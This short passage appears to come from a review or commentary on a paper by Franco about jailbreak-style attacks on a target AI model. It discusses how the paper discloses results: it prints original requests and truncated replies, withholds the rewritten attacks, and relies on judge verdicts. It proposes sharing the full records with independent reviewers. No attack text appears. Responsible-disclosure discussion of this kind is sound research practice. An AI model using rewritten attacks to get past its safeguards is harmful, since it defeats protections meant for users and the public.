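Franco's paper partly follows this approach. It prints some of the original requests and the start of the target's replies, stopping before any usable instructions, but leaves out the rewritten attacks. This limits the harm, but readers can't check the judges' verdicts from the openings alone. Giving a few independent reviewers the complete records would allow that check without making the attacks public.
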